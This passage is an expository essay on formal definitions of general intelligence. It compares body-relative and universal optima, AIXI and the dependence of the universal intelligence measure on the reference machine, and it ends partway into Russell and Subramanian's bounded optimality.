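# General intelligence defined relative to a body or a set of actions, and whether its optimum can be objective

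## Rating a system against the best that could be done

In AI research, general intelligence usually means the ability to do well at many different tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Several researchers have tried to define this mathematically, most of them by describing the best possible performance, or optimum, and rating a system's intelligence by how close it comes. Some use the best that any system could do across every environment a computer could simulate, while others use the best that one particular machine could do with its own sensors, motors and computing speed. The choice affects which systems count as intelligent, and whether the optimum is something a researcher discovers or a consequence of something the researcher picked.

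### The parts of a rating

Most of the proposals use a setup from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The system under test is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. On each turn, the environment sends an observation, usually with a number that serves as the reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, draw the actions from a finite list such as left, right, up and down, called the *action set*. Games, puzzles and exams all fit this setup, provided someone can state when the reward comes.

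A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does given what has happened so far or, if the rule involves chance, how probable each action is. Two programs with different code have the same policy if they always respond in the same way. The *body* is the physical means by which the agent senses, computes and acts. It determines which observations arrive, which actions are available, and how much computing the agent can do before its next move is due, so it also determines which policies the agent can carry out.

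An *optimal* policy is one that no available policy beats, but it need not always succeed. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each. The optimal policy is to guess "one" every time, which loses half the rounds. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads more than two times in three, "two" becomes the better guess. A player who has not yet seen the coins land must assume how likely each bias is. This assumption is a *prior*, a set of weights on the possible environments before any evidence comes in.

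Optimality also needs a measure of success, which is harder to choose when rewards are spread over time. In Legg and Hutter's example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at around round 640 and stays ahead from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much the later rounds count, and nothing inside either agent determines that. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) places the utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, outside both agent and environment, as part of the problem the designer has to solve.

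With these parts in hand, the best possible performance for a body $b$ is

$$\text{best}(b)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_b}\ \sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\,V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here $\Pi_b$ is the set of policies the body $b$ can carry out, $\mu$ runs over the possible environments, $p(\mu)$ is the weight on each, and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the expected success of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to choose $p$ and whether $b$ should appear in the formula at all.

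### Two robots in a corridor

An invented example shows what depends on $b$. A robot starts in the middle of a row of five cells, and food lies at the left end or the right end with equal chance. The robot can see from the start which end holds the food, and it has two moves, just enough to reach either end. With body A it can step left or right, and with body B it can step only right.

For body A there are four possible pairs of moves. A plan assigns one pair to "food on the left" and one to "food on the right", which makes sixteen plans. Nine of them never reach the food, six reach it at one end only and so succeed half the time, and one succeeds every time by going left twice if the food is on the left and right twice if it is on the right. The best possible success rate in A is therefore 100%. Body B can only go right twice, which succeeds half the time whatever the program, so the best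 possible rate in B is 50%.

Suppose the robot with body A runs a sloppy program that heads for the food 60% of the time, whichever end holds it, and for the wrong end otherwise. The robot with body B runs a program that always steps right twice, which finds the food 50% of the time. The program in A finds more food, but the program in B ranks higher when each is compared with the best its body allows, because it achieves all of what is possible in B while the other achieves only 60% of what is possible in A. To improve the robots, an engineer would rewrite A's software and change B's wheels.

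Both ratings are correct. The example shows that "the best possible performance" is an incomplete definition of intelligence, because it does not specify whether the body stays fixed while the policy varies. One could also let the body vary and look for the best pair of body and program, in which case B is no longer a candidate.

The body here includes the camera and processor as well as the wheels. A blindfolded robot with body A can still step both ways, but it can no longer match its moves to the position of the food, so its ceiling falls to 50%, the same as B's. A processor too slow to interpret the camera image before the first move would have the same effect.

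There is a decent case for each kind of rating. Legg and Hutter argue for leaving the machine's resources out of the definition of intelligence, because nobody would call a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. An extreme version of the corridor supports them. If the robot is bolted to the floor of the middle cell, the best possible success rate is 0%, which every program achieves, including an empty one, so the robot is optimal under a rating purely relative to the body.

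Russell and Subramanian, by contrast, complain that no real program can meet the usual ideal of perfect rationality, and that this has left a wide gap between theory and the building of actual systems. An unreachable standard is little help to someone designing for a particular computer. Animal testing gives another reason to take the body into account. Legg and Hutter report that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so an experimenter who tests rats by sight measures their vision as well as their learning. The super-rat argument is a reason not to give extra credit for a small brain, but it is no objection to asking whether an existing brain or processor could be put to better use.

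Whether intelligence requires a body is a separate dispute, though it uses much of the same vocabulary. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for generally intelligent agents, but perhaps not sufficient. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defends the position in its title, where grounding means roughly a tie between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. Neither view settles whether to compare a robot with the best its own body allows. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) is more relevant because it holds that the general notion of intelligence should not be tied to any particular embodiment. That is a reason to keep the human body out of the definition, but it leaves open whether each system should be rated against the best its own body allows.

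### What "objective" can mean

Researchers on both sides claim objectivity, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Legg and Hutter call their measure, universal intelligence, objective because, they say, it involves no subjective criteria. It measures an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. They also concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective" because of that dependence. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, calls any claim about the performance of software alone "subjective", since the hardware that runs the software also affects the result.

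It helps to pull three meanings apart. The division is new here, and none of these authors draws it in this form.

In the weakest sense, an optimum is objective if there is a fact of the matter about it once the body, the environments and the measure of success are given. The 50% ceiling for body B is objective in this sense, because anyone who lists B's possible moves will arrive at the same figure.

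A stronger demand is that *the answer does not change with the encoding or description*. Renumbering the corridor's cells from right to left changes no success rate. But suppose nobody knows how often the food lies at each end, and a researcher weights each possibility by the length of its description, halving the weight for every extra bit. In a code where "right end" takes one bit and "left end" takes two, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, or two to one in favour of the right. The program in B then scores 67% and beats the sloppy program in A, which scores 60% wherever the food is. If the two codewords are swapped, the program in B scores 33% and loses, even though the robots and the corridor are the same. The reference machine in universal intelligence has the same role as this code, with far more environments to encode.

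The most demanding sense is that *the answer needs no chosen weights over goals or environments*. Some judgements about the corridor pass this test. The careful program in A finds the food whichever end it is at, so no other program can do better under any weighting. Stepping right twice is the best policy for B under every weighting, although its success rate depends on the weights. With A blindfolded, which policy is best also depends on the weights, because the robot should go to the end where the food is more likely to be.

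Without the weights, policies can only be compared case by case. One policy beats another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and a policy that no other policy beats is *Pareto optimal*. This leaves many pairs unranked. The sloppy program in A does better than the program in B when the food is on the left (60% against 0%) and worse when it is on the right (60% against 100%). Ranking them requires deciding how much each end counts, and the program in B does better overall once the food lies on the right more than 60% of the time.

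Weights are not always arbitrary. If a person places the food by tossing a fair coin, the even odds are a fact about that corridor, just as its length is. But for general intelligence, the list of environments is supposed to cover everything a system might meet, and nobody has counted how often each one occurs. Giving every case the same weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the cases are divided. If we split "left end" into "left end, on a plate" and "left end, on the floor", and give those two cases and "right end" a third each, the ceiling for body B drops from 50% to 33%.

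### The proposals in order of date

Rating a program against the limits of its machine is an older idea than rating it against every computable environment. Horvitz was using the phrase "bounded optimality" in 1987, and in 1995 Russell and Subramanian defined it exactly as being the best program that a given machine can run, for given environments and a given utility function. Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, in 2000, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter published universal intelligence, a measure on which AIXI gets the top score. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, made the measure relative to prior distributions over goals and environments, because people and practical AI systems are partly specialised. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, objected that Legg's measure and Russell's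 both treat the agent as separate from its world, and they defined an agent that the environment itself computes. Leike and Hutter published their negative results about AIXI and the reference machine in 2015. In 2019 Chollet moved the emphasis from performance to learning, and defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and priors into new skills. Bennett then formalised the body as a *vocabulary*, the finite set of facts that a given body can realise, and asked which policy is best within a vocabulary before asking which vocabulary is best. In his later survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) orders systems without using weights, counting one system as more adaptable than another if it completes a superset of the other's tasks. By that rule, a careful program in body A ranks above anything that body B can run.

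## Universal intelligence and its dependence on a reference machine

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence covers infinitely many environments, which cannot all have the same weight. Most of the dispute about the measure concerns how to set the weights.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Each environment $\mu$ in the set $E$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter admit only rules whose probabilities a computer can calculate, because most of the others have no finite description and nobody could run a test in them. The environments can still be random. For example, a program can state that each toss of a coin has a probability of one half, even though no program can predict the results.

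$V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\mu$. Researchers usually reduce later rewards by a discount factor, but Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without adjustable parameters. They therefore admit only environments whose rewards cannot total more than 1, so how much early and late rewards count is part of each environment's definition. That definition also includes what earns a reward, so weighting environments also weights goals.

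$K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, including a simulation of any other computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long record of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter defend this by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

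Suppose only three environments exist, whose shortest programs have 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that earns the full reward only in the simplest environment scores 0.125, while an agent that earns it only in the other two scores about 0.032. On the real measure, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to score very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

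### AIXI

The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI. It starts with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its prior. After each *percept*, an observation together with its reward, it raises the weights of the environments that made the percept likely and lowers the rest. The weighted average of all their predictions is the *universal mixture* $\xi$. If $e_k$ is the percept on turn $k$, $r_k$ the reward in it and $m$ the last turn, AIXI chooses its next action by

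$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid \text{history},a_{t:m}).$$

The sums average over what might happen, and the maximisations represent the agent's later choices, so AIXI plans through every possible future before each move. No computer can run AIXI because no program can calculate $K$ for every string.

AIXI's top score follows almost directly from the definitions, because the agent maximises the same weighted sum that the measure uses as its score. This leaves open whether there is a good reason to choose those particular weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defends them, describing the prior as "not an arbitrary choice" on the ground that it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length.

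### Why Legg and Hutter called the measure objective

Hutter (2012) describes universal intelligence as a formal, objective and non-anthropocentric measure in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter's comparison of intelligence tests counts a test as objective if it does not rely on subjective assessments, such as the opinions of human judges. The Turing test does not meet this criterion because its result can change with the judges. Universal intelligence requires no judges and, unlike an IQ score, does not rate a system relative to a population.

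Legg and Hutter also argue that universal intelligence avoids cultural bias. The designers of an IQ test pick the kinds of puzzle they think important and decide how much each kind counts. Universal intelligence includes every computable environment, and all the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so Legg and Hutter regard computation as more fundamental than any one culture's list of puzzles. This is a good argument for including every computable environment, but it does less to justify the weights, because they depend on program length, and two computers that can compute the same things may need programs of very different lengths.

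The measure still depends on part of the agent's body, its possible actions and percepts. Legg and Hutter assume that both sets are finite. Leike and Hutter do too, which helps them guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Every environment in $E$ has to accept those actions and return those percepts. An agent with two moves and an agent with four therefore face different sets of environments, so their scores come from different tests unless someone translates one set of moves into the other. The formula leaves out the rest of the body, including how long the agent takes to compute a move, and treats the agent as separate from its environment. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score especially high, since much of the human brain specialises in signals from human sense organs.

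### What a change of machine does to the weights

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the *invariance theorem*. If a second reference machine can simulate the first using a program $q$, then every program for the first machine also works on the second once $q$ is prepended. Switching to the second machine therefore lengthens the shortest program for any string by at most the length of $q$, a fixed number of bits that hardly matters for very long strings.

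In universal intelligence, however, complexity appears in an exponent, so a shift of $c$ bits can multiply or divide a weight by $2^c$. In the example with three environments, suppose that a different machine needs 6 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second. The specialist in the first environment now scores about 0.016 and its rival about 0.126, so changing each complexity by at most three bits has reversed their order. Legg and Hutter concede this dependence but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple. They suggest limiting how many states and symbols the machine may have.

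Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, collect several estimates of how many bits the choice of machine adds or removes in practice. Andrey Kolmogorov thought that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, which is small compared with the complexity of *War and Peace*. Leonid Levin objected that only tens of bits are tolerable where complexity appears in an exponent. Even a hundred bits can change a weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Bauwens and colleagues compare the difference to the size of an interpreter for one programming language written in another, and arrive at a rough range of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

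Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how badly the choice of reference machine can skew the measure. His construction can favor any environment, such as chess. On the machine he describes, the one-bit program "1" runs chess. A program that starts with between one and ten zeros and then a one never halts. After eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would, so it is still universal. But chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2048. On this machine, Deep Blue would score close to the maximum, and the table-keeping learner would score almost nothing if it never won a game.

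Giving environments equal weight can leave the measure unable to rank agents. Hibbard considered environments that have a fixed finite number of states and can never revisit a state, and gave them all the same weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a certain reward for an action in a certain state, there is another that differs only in that reward, and the agent can't learn from earlier events which of the two it is in. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result because its weights are unequal, so it can rank agents only because it favours some environments over others.

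Hibbard also questions whether Occam's razor belongs in the formula. It is a principle for learners, who should prefer short explanations, but the environments in the formula serve as test questions. Longer programs can produce harder questions, and one could argue that harder questions should count for more. He concedes that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

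### Why interaction is worse than prediction

Leike and Hutter examine how a poor choice of reference machine affects AIXI. They start from *Solomonoff induction*, which uses the same kind of weights to predict a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. If a program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors.

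In an example from Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, a coin is tossed a million times, and a universal machine is built on which the one-bit program "0" prints exactly the resulting record. The machine gives the record a probability above 1/2, where an ordinary machine would give it roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A predictor that uses this machine starts with a strong bias toward the record, but the first bit that differs from the record rules that hypothesis out. However, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the bound on errors, though finite for any given sequence, can be arbitrarily large.

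An agent that acts does not get this automatic correction, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If it starts out giving high weight to the hypothesis that pressing the red button is disastrous, it will not press the button, so it never gets the evidence that would refute the hypothesis. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may not learn what would have happened if it had taken the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible.

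Leike and Hutter rely mainly on a short lemma. Scaling down the weights of any universal mixture and giving the freed weight to any single computable environment produces another universal mixture, because every environment still has some positive weight. In one application, they choose an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and any other leads to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and share the remaining 0.001 among all the others. A policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with a wrong action scores below 0.001. No policy scores in between, so an agent's measured intelligence depends almost entirely on its first action.

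### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes every policy optimal. Suppose AIXI has a fixed lifetime of $m$ turns and two actions, 0 and 1. A new reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key and runs the rest on the old machine. If the key's bit for the current turn is 1, the new machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the program. Each old program now exists in $2^m$ versions, one for every key, all with the same length and therefore the same weight.

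If the agent's lifetime is one turn and a program rewards action 1, the agent earns the reward by choosing 1 under the key 0 and by choosing 0 under the key 1. The two keys have equal weight, so either action has an expected reward of one half. With more turns, the key has a new bit for each turn, so the agent learns nothing from earlier turns about the next. All actions therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's choice depends entirely on the rule for breaking ties. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and the construction stops working if AIXI's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

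The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling because it needs no fixed lifetime. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 99% of the total weight is on $\nu$ and about 1% on $\xi$.

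While AIXI follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. If AIXI departs from $\pi$, it expects no reward under $\nu$ and at most a reward of 1, the maximum, under $\xi$, for a weighted average below 0.01. If it keeps following $\pi$, it expects whatever $\pi$ earns under $\xi$. AIXI will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as the expected reward of doing so is more than 1% of the maximum.

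Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Let $\pi$ be a policy that predicts every third bit correctly. An AIXI with a prior dogmatic about $\pi$ also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling one arm of a slot machine forever if that arm pays anything at all. The prior doesn't have this effect if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the agent then ignores the bad future that the prior predicts for deviating from the policy.

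### What this does to the ranking of agents

Three corollaries extend these results to universal intelligence. Corollary 13 changes the machine inside AIXI while keeping the measure fixed. Some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the minimum, so an AIXI that is dogmatic about such a policy does too. Corollary 14 changes the measure instead, putting nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any policy that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Corollary 15 shows that every computable policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

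AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only when the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. Bennett later drew on these theorems to argue against rating software separately from hardware.

Pareto optimality does not require weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that it rules out no policy when the comparison covers all computable environments. In the corridor of the previous section, it would at least rule out a plan that never reaches the food.

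They suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ beats $\pi$, so that $\pi$ never does better than $\tilde\pi$. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. A "buddy environment" replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. In the corridor, this would mean adding a version in which the food appears in the middle cell for robots that stay put.

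Together, the proof and Hibbard's machine imply that if two policies' expected rewards differ in at least one environment, either policy can be ranked higher by choosing a suitable reference machine. By the buddy argument, each policy does better than the other in some environment. Hibbard's construction can give either of those environments half of the weight and make the weight of every other environment negligible.

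### Which kinds of optimality remain

Leike and Hutter review the notions of optimality that researchers had proposed for general agents. The table lists each notion, what it requires, and the problem they found with it.

| Notion | What a policy must do | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | Get the highest expected reward in the environment it is actually in | Someone must know the environment in advance |
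| Pareto optimal | Have no rival that does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Balanced Pareto optimal | Get the highest universal intelligence | Depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimising | Approach the best possible value in every environment of a class that allows this | The class of all computable environments does not allow it |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | Shrink the gap to the best value to zero in every computable environment | Impossible |
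| Weakly asymptotically optimal | Shrink the average gap over time to zero in every computable environment | Possible, but AIXI fails |

Some recent accounts still repeat the older claims. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), for example, describes ordinary AIXI as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising. But every policy is Pareto-optimal, and AIXI is self-optimising only in narrower classes of environments. In some classes, AIXI-like agents do well whatever their prior. Leike and Hutter mention ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can always recover from a mistake. AIXI-like agents do well in these environments if they look further ahead as they age.

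Weak asymptotic optimality is the only notion in the table that is achievable, excludes some policies and does not depend on the reference machine. The agent BayesExp satisfies it by adding extra exploration to Bayesian planning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding an exploration component to AIXI and suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

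But to guarantee that it misses nothing, BayesExp has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard also ignores irreversible damage. If an agent falls into a trap where every action earns almost nothing, the best available value is almost nothing too, so the gap closes and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good criterion and leave open what a better one would be.

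### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree that their reference machines are unnatural, but excluding them because nobody would choose them requires a rule that separates natural machines from the others. One candidate is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

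A second difficulty may be that limiting the number of extra bits one machine needs to simulate another could let through a machine that favours a simple bad policy, although it would reliably exclude machines that favour complicated ones. By their own figures, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs about seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the number of bits is roughly the length of a description of the ordinary machine, the policy $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. If $\pi$ is as simple as "do nothing", this description may be short too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* concludes from this kind of result that any class of machines that is good for induction must not allow arbitrary reweighting of the environments.

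Müller tried to find natural machines without starting from a standard one. He noticed that his bad machine can simulate an ordinary machine after a single extra bit, while an ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit record to simulate the bad one. This suggested that unnatural machines may generally be hard to simulate. He imagined a random walk over all universal machines, in which each random input bit turns the current machine into one it can simulate. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, those frequencies would measure how natural each machine is, and averaging over machines with these weights would remove the arbitrary choice.

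Müller showed that a random walk over all universal machines does not settle into stable frequencies. The proof uses a chain of machines in which the walk moves from the $i$-th machine to the next with probability $1-2^{-i}$. These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that a walk starting on the chain has at least a 28% chance of staying on it forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but no single set is best, because relabelling all the outputs of one that works by some computable rule gives another that works equally well. Since strings stand for objects only under some naming scheme, Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into the same ambiguity.

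A more modest solution would be for researchers to agree on a reference machine by convention. Bauwens and colleagues report that Levin and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin each proposed a specific machine, but that apparently nobody else made any essential use of either. Chaitin's was based on the programming language Lisp. John Tromp later built one from combinatory logic, a minimal formal language, with a universal program of only 425 bits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers settle on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it stands out. Everyone could still write programs in a preferred language and count the interpreter as part of their prior knowledge. If this worked, two laboratories would at least report the same score for the same agent. The choice of machine would still be a convention,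 like the length of a metre, and another convention could rank the agents differently.

The best evidence that an ordinary choice of reference machine does little harm in practice comes from *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test by using random programs as environments. They generated the programs in BF, a language with eight instructions, after adding one for random numbers. Short programs come up more often by chance, so the sampling supplies the weighting without a calculation of $K$. They discarded programs that computed for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and for most agents they drew 10,000 programs per test.

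In episodes of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. An agent that acted at random came last, simple learners came in the middle, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. The results stayed qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the machine used or swapped the positions of observation and reward on its output. But in shorter episodes, which gave the agents less time to learn, MC-AIXI no longer came first.

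These were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness say they have a single data point. They also expect a machine resembling Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one resembling the logic language Prolog to favour environments built from logical rules. If the reference machine is more complex, they recommend that it resemble the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as in life. Hibbard similarly proposes environments written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. This would be a sensible way to build a test, but the weights would become a claim about our world that people could check and dispute, and the score would then depend on where the agent lives.

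*Realism about the external world* (2026) uses universal machines to define probabilities, and counts as predictions only the statements that hold for every choice of machine. This is standard practice in algorithmic information theory, where many theorems concern long-run behavior that isn't affected by the constant a change of machine can add. Applying the rule to universal intelligence would discard the entire ranking of policies, because for any two policies whose rewards ever differ, the first ranks higher under some machines and the second ranks higher under others.

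## The best program for a given machine

Universal intelligence puts no limit on how long an agent may compute before it acts. Russell and Subramanian call a program *bounded-optimal* if it does best among all the programs that a given computer, with fixed speed and memory, can run.

### Functions, programs and machines

Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent's function from its program. The *agent function* is a deterministic policy that gives an action for every possible history of percepts. The *agent program* $l$ is the code that produces those actions when it runs on a machine $M$. In each time step, the machine executes a limited number of the program's instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action, which may be a null action if the program is still computing. The same program can produce a different agent function on a slower machine because its answers come later.

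An agent function is *feasible* on $M$ if some program on $M$ produces it. This is a much stricter condition than being computable. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible only if the output arrives at the right time. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is not very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Even an environment with a short description can require extensive computation to predict, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes.

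Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with tournament chess against human grandmasters. The perfectly rational agent function earns the most expected points of all agent functions, feasible or not. A program could in principle find the right move by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but this might take $10^{50}$ times too long. The program would lose on time, so its play would not match the perfectly rational agent function.

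They therefore look for the best program instead of the best action:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\ \sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, $p(E)$ is the weight on environment $E$, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the utility of what happens when $l$ runs on $M$ in $E$.

A best program must exist if $\mathcal{L}_M$ is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Each has one expected score, and any finite list of scores has a highest one, though several programs may share it. An infinite list may not have a highest score. If the programs scored 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, there would always be a better one. This argument proves that a best chess program exists for the machine but doesn't identify it, and Russell and Subramanian say they are "not yet ready to announce"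 which one it is.

The statistician I. J. Good had proposed an intermediate standard, under which an agent deliberates in the best way for each decision. A chess program would analyse exactly the positions that lead it to the best move within the time limit. But working out which positions to analyse also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by scoring the whole program over all the situations it will face, so the score already includes the effect of any time spent managing its deliberation. A bounded-optimal program may still play a bad move that another program would have avoided, as long as no other program does better on average.

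### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several neural networks for reading the codes, and the slower ones are more accurate. They describe each network only by its running time and its quality, which is the expected score from acting on its answer. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When time runs out, the machine acts on the answer of the highest-quality network that has finished.

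They illustrate the arithmetic with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Which program is best depends on the kind of time pressure:

- With a fixed deadline, the machine should run only the best procedure that can finish in time. This is the 7-second procedure if the deadline is 8 seconds, and the 5-second procedure if it is 6.
- With a fixed cost for each second, it should run the one with the highest quality after subtracting the cost. At 0.05 per second, the three procedures net 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest one wins.
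- With an uncertain deadline, a list of several procedures can be better than any single one.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure has a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected score is 0.21. If the machine runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds, for an expected score of $0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$. The 5-second procedure alone also scores 0.25, so this problem has more than one optimal program. If the 2-second procedure's quality were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the pair would score 0.30 and beat any procedure run alone.

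Running a worse procedure after a better one never improves the answer and delays whatever comes next, so at least one of the best lists orders its procedures from lowest to highest quality. The designer therefore has at most $2^n$ lists to consider for $n$ procedures, and Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best one without checking them all.

They then simulated a sorter with 40 networks whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose steeply with running time at first, from about 59% for the 1-second network to 83% for the 2-second one. Letters arrived at random intervals. The best list and the best single network both performed best at around six letters a minute, where the list had an advantage of about 7% on the same hardware. Russell and Subramanian then kept the average interval at 20 seconds and made the arrivals more irregular. The best list's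 performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

These results assume that the designer knows how good each network is. Russell and Subramanian also consider a machine that has to learn its networks from examples. If each learned network is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a network's quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$.

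### Allowing for a faster machine

A small change in hardware can change which program is best. With a 6-second deadline, the machine should run the 5-second procedure, but on a processor 20% faster, the 7-second procedure finishes in 5.8 seconds and becomes the better choice. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and usually solve it by ignoring constant factors. They care much more about whether the time to sort $n$ items grows like $n\log n$ or like $n^2$ than about whether one computer runs the algorithm twice as fast as another.

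Russell and Subramanian's *asymptotic bounded optimality* carries this idea over to agents. A program $l$ has the property if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n>n_0$,

$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n).$$

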